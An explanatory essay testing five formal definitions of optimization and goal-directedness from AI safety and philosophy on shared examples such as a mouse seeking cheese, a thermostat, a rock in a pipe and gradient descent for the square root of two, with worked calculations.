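# Testing formal definitions of optimization and goal-directedness on the same examples

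## The five proposals and how examples test them

An optimizer is, loosely, anything that steers the world toward some outcomes and away from others. "Agent" and "goal-directed system" have similar meanings. Attempts to define these terms go back at least to the cyberneticians of the 1950s. AI safety researchers have resumed the effort because a machine that competently pursues a goal may be dangerous, and they want to be able to recognise one. Five proposed definitions are precise enough to test on examples.

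The proposals do not always agree. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly and blocks the water. Judged only by its result, the rock does very well, since hardly any rock of another size would have cut the flow as much. But in a wider pipe it would still lie there and let the water past. The paper uses this example against definitions based only on what a system actually does.

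Much of the argument in this field consists of applying a definition to a simple object and finding the result absurd. Applying all five definitions to the same cases makes it easier to see whether the absurdity comes from the definition or from the inputs chosen for it.

### The proposals

The oldest proposal measures improbability. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and finds the share that are at least as good as the actual outcome. A smaller share means stronger optimization. He measures optimization in bits, where each additional bit halves the share.

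In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a whole physical system that moves toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a broad set of starting states (the basin of attraction), and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball rolling in a valley counts as a weak optimizing system.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He considered the stance right where it is useful. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation with two kinds of description, a "device" that maps inputs to outputs and an "agent" that pursues some goal. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to calculate the probability that the observed behaviour came from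 an agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal with whatever degree of competence best fits those choices.

Finally, Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. The rock fails this adaptation criterion, but a firm passes if it would change its prices after learning that its customers had become more sensitive to them.

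Dennett's influence extends beyond the two proposals that set out to formalise his ideas. Kenton and colleagues allow that their definition can be read as an elaboration of his intentional stance, and Yudkowsky remarks that describing what a mind wants is useful only when it shortens the total description of events. Agreement among the five proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent ones would be.

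### The vocabulary

An example from MacDermott and colleagues helps define the terms. A mouse in the middle of a small grid sees cheese to its left or right, then moves left or right.

An *outcome* is whatever the definition scores, here cheese or no cheese. This division is a choice, since distinguishing outcomes by square and number of steps would give many more than two. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better without specifying by how much they differ. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, and an agent with a utility function maximises the expected value of that number.

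When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives five states ranked A < B < C < D < E and two gambles. The first gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the second gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states have utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4, but if E is worth 5 instead, the second is better. Multiplying every utility by the same positive factor or adding a constant to all of them makes no difference, because only their relative spacing counts. Kenton and colleagues score their mouse 1 for cheese and 0 otherwise, while MacDermott and colleagues use +1 and −1, so the two utility functions are equivalent for these purposes.

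A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. "Go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on" is a policy.

The *default distribution*, or baseline, gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization took place. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* offers two readings of it, as one's beliefs about the outcome if one does not act or if one takes some default action. These can give very different probabilities. For example, a mouse gets the cheese half the time if it moves at random, but never if it stays put.

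A *causal model* lists some variables, draws an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and states how each variable depends on its direct causes. In the mouse example, the cheese's position affects the mouse's movement, and together they determine whether the mouse eats. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, or replaces the rule that determines it, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Putting the cheese on the right by hand is an intervention, unlike observing that it is usually there.

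The timing of the intervention also matters. The mouse in *Discovering Agents* walks on ice and slips to the wrong side one time in four. Suppose someone polishes the ice until the mouse slips three times in four. If the change lasts over many trials and the mouse can learn from them, a mouse that adapts will aim away from the cheese, because that is now its best policy. If the change comes as a surprise in a single trial, the mouse's policy is already set. The adaptation criterion concerns lasting interventions. The slipperiness of the ice is a *mechanism variable*, meaning a variable that sets how another variable depends on its causes.

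### Whether, how much, and which part

People who argue about whether a thermostat is an optimizer may be asking different questions: whether any optimization is happening, how much of it there is, or which part of the system is the agent.

Yudkowsky answers "how much". A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defends the measure by comparing it to length: the length of an object says how much object there is, yet nobody would define an object as a thing that has length. On that commenter's view, the definition proper is that a system's state moves up an ordering, and the bits come afterwards. (Other commenters were not satisfied, largely because the bits depend on what the observer believed beforehand.)

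Flint's definition addresses whether a system is optimizing, with robustness as a matter of degree, but mostly does not identify which part does the optimizing. Flint compares asking whether a person's liver is the thing that optimizes for money to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. Kenton and colleagues consider the failure to identify a part a gap. To identify it, their method sorts a model's variables into decisions, objectives and everything else, without assigning degrees.

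MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is, for decision variables that the analyst has chosen. Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system and return the probability that it is an agent. A probability of 0.99 means that the observer is nearly sure the system is an agent, not that it is a very strong one.

Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system because it grows toward full size and recovers from lost branches. A tree can meet this definition even though no part of it is the agent doing the optimizing, so some disagreements disappear here.

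### The test procedure

1. Describe the system and say where it ends.
2. List the inputs that each definition needs.
3. Fix the inputs before looking at the verdict.
4. Compute the verdict.
5. Change one input, hold the rest, and see whether the verdict changes.
6. Record yes, no, a number, or no answer until someone specifies more.

| Definition | Inputs | Form of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization power (Yudkowsky) | Possible outcomes, preference ordering, default distribution, the outcome that occurred | Bits |
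| Optimizing system (Flint) | Possible states, basin of attraction, target set, the disturbances that count | Yes or no, with a degree of robustness |
| Intentional stance (Orseau and colleagues) | Record of inputs and outputs, candidate devices and candidate goals with prior weights, a model of the environment | Probability |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Causal model or access to the environment, decision variables, a utility function or a class of them, the policy | A number from zero up |
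| Adaptation criterion (Kenton and colleagues) | Ordinary and mechanism variables, results of interventions on both | Yes or no for each variable |

The third step matters most, because anyone free to choose a goal afterwards can find one for nearly anything. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a similar result for their version of Dennett's idea, showing that every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. Yudkowsky raises the same worry with a coin. If someone flips it thirty times and then supposes that a mind wanted exactly the resulting string, the flips count as thirty bits of optimization (own working: all strings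 are equally likely by default, and the observed one is ranked above the other 2³⁰ − 1).

A verdict or number labeled "own working" is one the cited authors did not publish, and its inputs appear next to it. Published verdicts appear with their authors' names.

For the fifth step, the input to vary first is often the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent but that a thermostat together with its designers is. Another input to try is how the model is drawn. MacDermott and colleagues complain that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent when the causal model of a mouse includes mechanism variables and finds none when the model of the same mouse omits them. One could reply that the second model lacks an input the definition requires, so the correct entry is "no answer" rather than "no". That reply seems fair, but the analyst must still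 decide what counts as a mechanism, and the complaint was partly about that.

This is why "no" and "no answer" need separate entries. In Flint's treatment, whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing is another question that has, in general, no answer.

### Choosing the cases

Some examples are included because a definition that got them wrong would be of little use. The main positive example is a mouse looking for cheese. Two of the five proposals already include a worked example with a mouse, so there are published results to check against.

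The clear negatives fail in different ways, so testing a definition on only one of them would not be enough. Nudging a *billiard ball* while the balls are rolling changes where they all come to rest. A nudged *satellite* settles into a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. A *falling stone* is a harder case because it reliably reaches the ground, but Orseau and colleagues observe that "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the parabola, while Newton's laws give the whole path. The *rock in the pipe* has a perfect result, but no process behind it aimed at that result.

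Daniel Filan proposed two cases as problems for definitions of optimization, and Flint discusses both. A *bottle cap* keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which limits them to far fewer arrangements than they could otherwise take, so it tests whether a definition distinguishes holding something in place from bringing it there. A person without a *liver* would earn no money, so the liver tests whether a definition credits a necessary part with what the whole person does.

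The next examples are borderline cases, on which informed people disagree. The *thermostat* is the classic one. McGregor and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether thermostats and guided torpedoes count as agents. The *tree* is borderline because it has no mind but can recover from damage that would permanently disable any machine. The policy network of *AlphaGo*, the program that plays Go, only reacts to the current position when it runs without search, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description of the network than its list of weights.

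Other examples come from software. A *program that computes the square root of two* by gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce an error) still reaches the right answer if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through, whereas most programs would crash or print nonsense after such a change. A *trained policy* whose parameters no longer change tests whether behaviour learned in the past is enough for agency in the present. For a *language model*, even choosing the inputs to a definition is difficult, because it is unclear which outcomes to score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring the model against its own text would reveal very little.

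A single odd verdict could come from anything in the set-up. Pairs that differ in one feature narrow it down. There are three:

- a ball in a valley, alone and with a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom;
- a thermostat, alone and with its designers;
- a trained policy, alone and with the training process that produced it.

In the first pair, the target and the ball's possible starting positions stay the same, and the robot adds the ability to lift the ball over a barrier. It also adds a weakness, since flipping one bit in its memory may disable it or even reverse its goal. Any change in the verdict is therefore due to the robot. In the other two pairs, the object stays the same and the boundary widens to include its history.

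### What a counterexample can show

An absurd verdict would refute a definition that claimed to say what the word "optimizer" already means. But a definition can instead replace a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose, which the logical empiricist philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. He wanted people to clarify the vague concept informally first, with examples and counterexamples, and then judge the replacement by four standards, all of them matters of degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its article on Carnap, the new concept should be similar to the old one in its intended uses, exact, fruitful (one can state laws with it and connect it to theories that already work), and as simple as the other three standards allow.

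The similarity requirement allows a definition to depart considerably from ordinary usage. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against ordinary usage, because the new classification served their research better. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto and kept the other eight. Pluto's exclusion did not refute the definition, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* calls the example largely unproblematic.

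A defender of a definition can answer the usual kind of counterexample by showing that the definition doesn't give the unwanted result, or by accepting that result. Flint shows that the definition doesn't count a bottle cap as an optimizer, but accepts that it counts a tree as one. Flint argues that the intuition against the tree is mistaken, because people project their picture of a centralised mind onto everything that optimizes. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their definition requires including the designers of a thermostat, though they admit this may seem inconvenient.

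Accepting an odd result from a definition is reasonable if the result is useful, and special pleading if it isn't. Reclassifying whales as mammals was useful. The odd result for the thermostat might be too, because if simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, then someone worried about a trained system should also examine its training. Calling a bottle cap an optimizer has no obvious use.

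Other counterexamples show that a definition is inexact. For example, two people describe the same mouse in two legitimate ways, apply the same definition, and get opposite answers. These counterexamples look more serious, since the everyday word was replaced for the sake of exactness. They can't be defended as acceptable departures from everyday usage, the way excluding whales from "fish" can.

Peter Strawson objected to the whole method, writing that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject" and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap answered that many such problems arose only because ordinary language is imprecise, so nothing is lost when they disappear. Strawson's worry still has some force here. If people fear machines with goals of their own, an exact definition is no use to them unless it still describes the machines they fear.

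Carnap's account also allows several replacements for one vague concept, none of them the correct one. His own work on "confirmation" shows why that can be necessary. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis is likely given the evidence, but also when the evidence merely makes the hypothesis likelier than before. Evidence that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to 10% confirms it only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some of these assumptions belonged to one sense and some to the other, and Carnap resolved the paradox by separating the two senses. "Optimizer" may well have more than one sense too, and if it does, one of the five definitions can count a rock as an optimizer and another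 can exclude it without either being wrong.

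## Optimization as improbability of the outcome

Yudkowsky's optimization power for an outcome x is minus the base-2 logarithm of the default probability of doing at least as well:

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y ranked at or above x

If the default distribution p makes eight outcomes equally likely, the second best outcome scores 2 bits because it is in the top quarter. The best scores 3 bits, and the worst scores 0 because an outcome at least that good was certain.

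When an action may lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by its expected bits, which is the sum of each outcome's bits weighted by its probability under that action. An action with an equal chance of producing the best or the worst of the eight outcomes scores 1.5 bits (own working).

With averaging, an action that changes nothing still scores about 1.09 bits, because the eight outcomes stay equally likely (own working: the mean of −log₂(k/8) for k from 1 to 8). An action's score therefore means little until one compares it with the score of doing nothing.

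### What the user has to supply

The formula needs an ordering, a set of outcomes and a default distribution, and each of them can change the number a great deal.

Reversing the ordering turns the second best of eight into the seventh best, and its score falls from 2 bits to 0.19 (own working). Ties also affect the score. Alex Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, ranks the results of three coin flips by the number of heads. Heads-heads-tails ties with the other two sequences that have two heads, and it scores 1 bit. A more specific preference gives the same result a higher score. For someone who wanted exactly heads-heads-tails and was indifferent among the rest, it scores 3 bits (own working).

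The *set of outcomes* affects the score if one counts outcomes equally, which *Measuring Optimization Power* allows when there are finitely many. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* pointed out that anyone can then look like a superb optimizer by listing a huge number of ways for the laws of physics to break and ranking them all last. Adding 1,016 such outcomes to the eight raises the second best's score from 2 bits to 9 (own working). Weighting outcomes by default probability mostly solves this, since the impossible ones get no weight.

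The *default distribution* is the hardest of the three to choose. In a reply under the same post, someone builds a robot to tidy a room and believes that without the robot the room would be tidy with probability 1/2048. When the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits. If a flatmate had a 1/2 chance of tidying the room anyway, the same work would score 1 bit (own working). A default probability of zero would make the score infinite, so the reply rules out default probabilities of zero.

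In one of Altair's examples, space probes land on a foggy planet and roll to the bottom of a crater hidden by the fog. Their clustering is surprising to someone who knows only that the planet is roughly round, but not to someone who knows about the crater. Suppose the bottom takes up a thousandth of the area where a probe might have come to rest. A probe at the bottom then counts as about 10 bits of optimization for the first observer, and 0.01 bits for an observer who has mapped the crater and gives the bottom a 99% chance (this report's calculation, with invented figures). In another example, a rocket carries samples back to Earth. Altair considers spreading the default probability over the whole volume of space containing both planets, over all outcomes that release the same energy, or over all orbits with that energy that pass through the launch point. He accepts that there is not always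 an objective choice, so the number of bits depends on which expectation one wants to measure against.

### Bits and expected utility can disagree

A counterexample from 2023 shows that an ordering of outcomes leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. Three outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one third. One action makes the middle outcome certain, and another gives an even chance of the best or the worst.

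| Action | Expected utility | Expected bits (own working) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the default alone | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 |
| Even gamble on best and worst | 2 | 0.79 |

The first row makes the result worse than it first appears. The certain outcome is better than the default but has fewer bits, while the gamble is worse than the default but has more.

The formula received only an ordering of the outcomes, so a defender could argue that it can't be blamed for ignoring the utilities. If the middle outcome were worth 1 instead of 3, the gamble would be the better action, but the bits would be the same. However, averaging the bits treats them as utilities, here 0, 0.58 and 1.58, and these values come from the default distribution rather than from anybody's preferences. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes the related complaint that using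 the bits to compare agents in a world with chance turns the problem into one of maximising reward, for which an ordering alone is not enough.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to put utilities into the formula directly. It replaced the share of default *probability* on outcomes at least as good as the actual one with the share of default *expected utility* that comes from them, measuring every utility from the worst outcome. This baseline keeps the score the same when utilities are rescaled, but it also lets an outcome that never happens change the score. According to the post, adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low.

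The addition does change the score, but seems to move it in the opposite direction from the one the objection claims. In the example above, the best outcome supplies 4/7 of the default expected utility and scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome with utility −1000 changes that share to 1004/3007 and raises the score to 1.58 bits (own working). As the impossible outcome gets worse, the utilities of the real outcomes, measured from it, become nearly equal, and the formula approaches Yudkowsky's. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't nearly double the score.

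### Six requirements and what they leave

Claude Shannon found a standard measure of information, in bits, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* aimed for a similar measure of optimization. In a follow-up in August 2023, MacDermott and colleagues listed the properties such a measure should have. The measure takes the default distribution, the distribution an action produces and a utility function, and returns a number. The last column of the table refers to a proposal by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, explained below.

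| Requirement | Meaning | Yudkowsky | Garrabrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Tiny changes in probabilities or utilities never make the score jump | Fails | Holds |
| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive factor changes nothing | Holds | Holds |
| Translation | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | Holds | Holds |
| Zero point | An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero | Fails | Holds |
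| Strict monotonicity | Higher expected utility always means a higher score | Fails | Holds |
| Convex-linearity | Choosing at random between two actions scores the weighted average of their scores | Holds | Fails |

Yudkowsky's measure fails continuity because it jumps when two outcomes tie in utility. As the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 toward 4, the best outcome stays at 1.58 bits, then drops to 0.58 bits when the two utilities are equal (own calculation).

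MacDermott and colleagues proved that a measure meets all six requirements only if it scores each action by its expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and multiplied by some positive factor.

The proof starts from convex-linearity, which means that an action's score is an average of scores for single outcomes. Scaling and translation mean that these outcome scores are the same for all equivalent utility functions. By strict monotonicity, they rank all gambles as the original utilities do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. The zero point fixes the constant, so only the factor remains free.

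This is a problem because of a seventh, informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird. MacDermott and colleagues wanted a measure that would give new insights, as information does for probability, and renaming expected utility would not do that. They allow that a clever choice of factor might still be interesting, since the factor can depend on the default distribution and the utilities, but they take the theorem as fairly strong evidence against this.

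A commenter on the earlier post had suggested two candidates, both of which belong to this family apart from edge cases. The first is the number of standard deviations the action adds to expected utility, using the standard deviation of utility under the default. The second is the fraction of the possible improvement that the action achieves. In the three-outcome example, the certain middle outcome scores 0.39 on the first and 0.40 on the second, and the gamble scores about −0.20 on both (own working). These scores are sensible and easy to read, but they add no information beyond the expected utilities.

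A reader of the follow-up questioned the requirements of a zero point and strict monotonicity. In the reader's example, someone wants income, and a menial job pays better than robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it. Under those requirements, the job scores higher, but the reader saw no reason to assume that the robbery took less optimization. One answer was that people may want to credit only useful optimization, no matter how hard the useless kind is.

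*How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that Yudkowsky's measure, which is in bits, captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. It argues that a machine is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reply counted this as a merit of the measure, because if half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, the problem itself limits how much another hundred bits can add.

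The bits measure how hard an outcome is to find by random guessing, which can differ from how hard it is to compute. A commenter in the 2012 discussion compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient method. If a random guess is equally likely to solve either problem, a pocket calculator doing the subtraction gets the same number of bits as a machine that solves the logic problem efficiently, though the second machine would transform computer science. Yudkowsky accepts this kind of difference. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he treats effort and impressiveness as more complicated ideas that depend on who is searching, since chess might look as easy to a sufficiently capable mind as water running downhill looks to people.

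### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Garrabrant's proposal counts both how far an action moves the world and whether the move was worth anything. It measures distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard quantity from information theory. For two distributions p and q,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

Efficient codes assign short strings to likely messages. D(p‖q) is the average number of extra bits per message needed when the messages come from p but the code was designed for q. It is zero only when p and q are the same. Swapping p and q usually changes the value, and the value is infinite if something has positive probability under p but zero probability under q.

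The score of an action that raises expected utility is the smallest divergence D(p‖p′) from the default distribution p to any distribution p′ with at least as much expected utility as the one the action produced. If the action's own distribution diverges from the default by more than this, the excess was not needed to reach that expected utility and does not add to the score. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest divergence needed to bring its result back up to the default's expected utility.

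In the three-outcome example, the closest distribution that is as good as getting the middle outcome for certain gives the worst, middle and best outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The certain outcome therefore scores 0.14 bits and the gamble scores −0.02 (own working), both now with the correct sign.

This proposal loses convex-linearity. If two outcomes, good and bad, each have default probability 1/2, an action that brings about the good one 90% of the time scores 0.74 bits. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide between this action and doing nothing scores 0.13 bits, not the average of 0.37 (own working). Individual outcomes no longer have their own numbers of bits that one could average. MacDermott and colleagues compare this to having Shannon's entropy, the average information in a message, without having the information in any particular message. They consider the proposal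 interesting and not obviously weird.

This measure behaves strangely near certainty. A tidying robot that succeeds 99% of the time scores 6.6 bits, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 10.0. A robot that never fails scores infinity, because the default allows an untidy room and the robot's distribution rules one out. Yudkowsky's measure gives the same robots 10.89, 10.99 and 11 bits (own working for all figures, with the default of 1/2048). Perhaps no real robot is certain to succeed. Still, the last tenth of a percent adds almost nothing to Yudkowsky's score and an unlimited amount to the other, even though an owner might never see the 99.9% robot fail.

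### Utility as description length

John Wentworth converts utilities to bits in another way. He gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, then uses an efficient code for that distribution, so outcomes with higher utility get shorter descriptions. For utilities 0, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 8 and 16, the probabilities are 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64, and the descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits (own working). An outcome's description length is a constant minus its utility, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the expected length of a description of the world.

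Wentworth illustrates this with a pile of lumber described using a code designed for a house. Building the house shortens the description. The expected length is the sum of the world's entropy (roughly, how unpredictable it is) and its KL divergence from the distribution the code was designed for. An agent that maximises utility can therefore be seen as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model.

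*Towards Measures of Optimisation* explains why this quantity, though expressed in bits, isn't a useful measure of optimization. In the example, the certain middle outcome takes 1 bit less to describe than the gamble, which is exactly the difference between their expected utilities. Multiplying every utility by ten leaves the preferences unchanged but raises the saving to 10 bits (own working). One bit here corresponds to one unit of utility, and that unit is arbitrary.

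A commenter suspected that real systems have a natural unit of utility. If a system chooses better options more often but doesn't always choose the best, the size of the utility differences could show how much a difference has to matter before it affects the system's choices. In reply, the commenter was asked where that unit comes from and how anyone would find it.

### Surprise as evidence

Yudkowsky says his measure can be used directly in Bayesian updating, so that a highly optimized event is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one under the null hypothesis. Bayes' rule instead uses the ratio of the probabilities of the exact observed result under the two hypotheses. For example, chance alone would produce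 an outcome of at least 10 bits only once in 1,024 tries. But if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer.

The two calculations agree in a special case. Suppose the second best of eight outcomes occurs. If an optimizer would have picked one of the top two at random, the ratio is 1/2 to 1/8, or 4 to 1, which matches the 2 bits. If the optimizer would always have picked the best, this outcome rules out the optimizer (own working). So converting bits into evidence requires an assumption about how strong the optimizer would be.

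Yudkowsky partly allows for this in his post. He says that some of the evidence must be used to infer what the supposed mind wants and how powerful it is, and only the rest can support the claim that the mind exists. The objection therefore counts against treating the bits alone as evidence of a mind, but not against using them to measure the amount of optimization.

Another worry is that whether something counts as an optimizer depends on what the observer knows. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader found it strange that learning how an agent works should make its behaviour less optimized, or that an algorithm should stop being an optimizer for the person who wrote it. An observer who knew everything would find nothing surprising, so nothing would count as an optimizer for them.

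The first reply was that the measure is of how surprising the outcome would be *if there were no optimizer*, whatever the observer actually expects. The tidying robot's score of 11 bits would go up if its owner became surer that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot.

The critics still objected that if the robot was always going to clean the room, the room without a robot is imaginary, and a physical quantity shouldn't depend on something imaginary. The defenders then proposed an experiment in which someone sets up the same messy room twice, first with the robot and then without it, and records what happens each time.

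The experiment is a good answer to the objection that the comparison is imaginary, but it doesn't determine a score by itself. If the second room is identical and nothing in it is random, it will be untidy every time, so the default probability of tidiness is zero and the robot scores infinitely many bits. To get 11 bits, someone has to decide which details of the room may vary between trials, and by how much. That choice supplies much of what the observer's beliefs supplied before.

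### The baseline has to forget the agent

Abram Demski raises a harder problem, using an example that Yudkowsky gave to explain intelligence. Yudkowsky is in a city he doesn't know, and a friend is driving him to the airport. He can predict that they will arrive, even though he can't predict any of the turns.

Yudkowsky doesn't know which turns the friend will take, but he doesn't believe that the friend turns at random. He expects the car to reach the airport in good time whichever way it turns, so if his beliefs are the baseline for measuring the friend's optimization power, arriving scores close to zero. For a sensible baseline, he has to forget that the driver is competent while remembering the streets, the car and the traffic. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need to find the agent first, to know what to forget. If so, the measure can only check agents that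 someone has already found.

Altair didn't find the forgetting so unnatural, because people admire a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation, and the comparison is usually meaningful. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that any satisfactory mathematical version would avoid relying on a separate method of detecting agents.

Altair has also proposed a baseline that doesn't require removing anything. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), he runs the system from each of a set of possible starting conditions and averages how many bits the state gains. He calls the difference between one run's gain and this average that run's *counterfactual optimization*. An unusual optimizer also contributes to the average, but the other runs dilute its effect.

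This avoids Demski's circle but requires choosing which starting conditions to include. If every probe starts at the same height on the rim of the crater and rolls to the bottom, every run gains the same number of bits and the counterfactual optimization of each is zero (own working). If the set also includes probes that land on flat ground elsewhere, the crater scores well again. A system that reaches its target from every starting condition in the chosen set scores zero, although doing so sounds like a strength.

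Demski's own alternative drops the artificial baseline and uses only Alice's honest beliefs. Roughly, Alice sees Bob as an agent pursuing some goal if, after learning what Bob chose, she would make the same choice herself to pursue that goal. The test gives a yes or no answer instead of a number of bits, but Alice can still compare Bob with Carol by learning both their choices and checking which one she would follow.

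### Ordering without a number

If every way of assigning a number to optimization has problems, we could drop the number and say only that a system optimizes when its state moves up some ordering, as Altair does. He calls Yudkowsky's quantity "absolute optimization" and would reserve "optimization power" for bits per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics.

In his view, utility functions belong to agents, which have to choose between gambles. Gradient descent and natural selection don't have to make such choices, so an ordering is enough for them. Dovetail, an AI safety research group, likewise defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states. Its *Order-theoretic optimization* argues that a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to apply to real systems, but concedes that an ordering alone usually can't show which of two trajectories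 is optimizing more strongly.

As with goals, the ordering has to be fixed in advance. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes a container with one gas in each half, though not as an objection. As the gases mix, the state moves up an ordering that ranks higher entropy above lower, so the container counts as optimizing for entropy.

The same post describes difficulties that arise even in a deterministic world. A system's state may rise, fall and rise again in rank, and ranks can't be averaged. Looking only at the final state doesn't work for the many processes that have no natural end. Requiring that the state never get worse would exclude anyone who accepts a loss now for a larger gain later, such as an investor. Altair answers that only the later state matters, and that anything worth remembering about the path belongs in the description of that state. This works once someone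 has chosen when to evaluate the state.

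## Optimization as robust convergence to a target

Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends toward a target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it. Unlike Yudkowsky's measure, this definition needs no default distribution.

### Applying the definition

In Flint's example of a building site, a team of builders lives in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint they have a reason to follow.

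1. *Configuration space:* every possible arrangement of everything in the chamber, including the builders.
2. *Target set:* the arrangements that contain a house matching the blueprint.
3. *Basin of attraction:* the arrangements with able builders and usable materials.
4. *Perturbations:* someone removes a few walls overnight, and the builders replace them the next day.

Building a house counts as optimization under this definition, within limits. A disturbance that killed the builders or burned the timber would take the system out of its basin of attraction, and no house would be built.

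The configuration space has to cover a complete physical system. For a computer, it consists of the arrangements of the computer's atoms, not just the numbers in a calculation. Flint requires this to avoid studying an inert part that something outside it is optimizing.

The analyst may also need to set a time limit. Any sealed system eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, including any house built inside it. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or judging the system only up to some time T. *Defining optimization*, a page of the Dovetail group's wiki, also treats optimization as something that may be temporary, because the laws of physics often let a system's state pass through all the possibilities given enough time.

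### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A self-driving car still reaches its destination if someone shifts it along the road, but perhaps not if someone alters critical bits in its computer's memory.

*Duality* is how cleanly the part that optimizes separates from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic, whereas a tree isn't. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers can make it move the vase somewhere else, but no such change makes a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree is in between, since growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic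 change in all its cells. Flint suggests that retargetability may point toward something like the concept of an agent.

Dualistic systems often tolerate disturbances to the object but not to the engine, which suggests a way to detect engines. One reader of the essay replied that a well-built AI would survive losing a server or some of its data and would still be the engine. Flint agreed that duality is a poor test for whether a system contains something like an AI.

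Another reader doubted that the size of a disturbance means much on its own. Flicking a switch is a tiny physical change, but it can turn off a powerful machine. The reader thought that to measure disturbances in an interesting way, one must already know which part is optimizing. This resembles Demski's objection that Yudkowsky's baseline requires finding the agent first. An analyst using Flint's definition can avoid the difficulty by listing the disturbances that count, but then the yes-or-no answer about whether a system is optimizing applies only to that list.

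### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimises the objective (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2. The slope of this function is 4x(x² − 2), and each step moves the estimate a little way downhill:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The program starts at 1.0, uses a step size of 0.001, and stops when the absolute value of the slope is less than 10⁻⁸. The slope at 1.0 is −4, so the first step moves the estimate to 1.004. The estimate is about 1.39 after 200 steps, and the program stops after about 1,300 steps, very close to 1.41421356 (own working).

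Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 5 after step 200. The next step takes it to 4.54, and after about 1,300 more steps it is back near the square root of two (own working). But the process is robust only to changes in the estimate. If someone changes the step size from 0.001 to 1 at the start, the estimate goes from 1 to 5, then to −455, and never recovers (own working).

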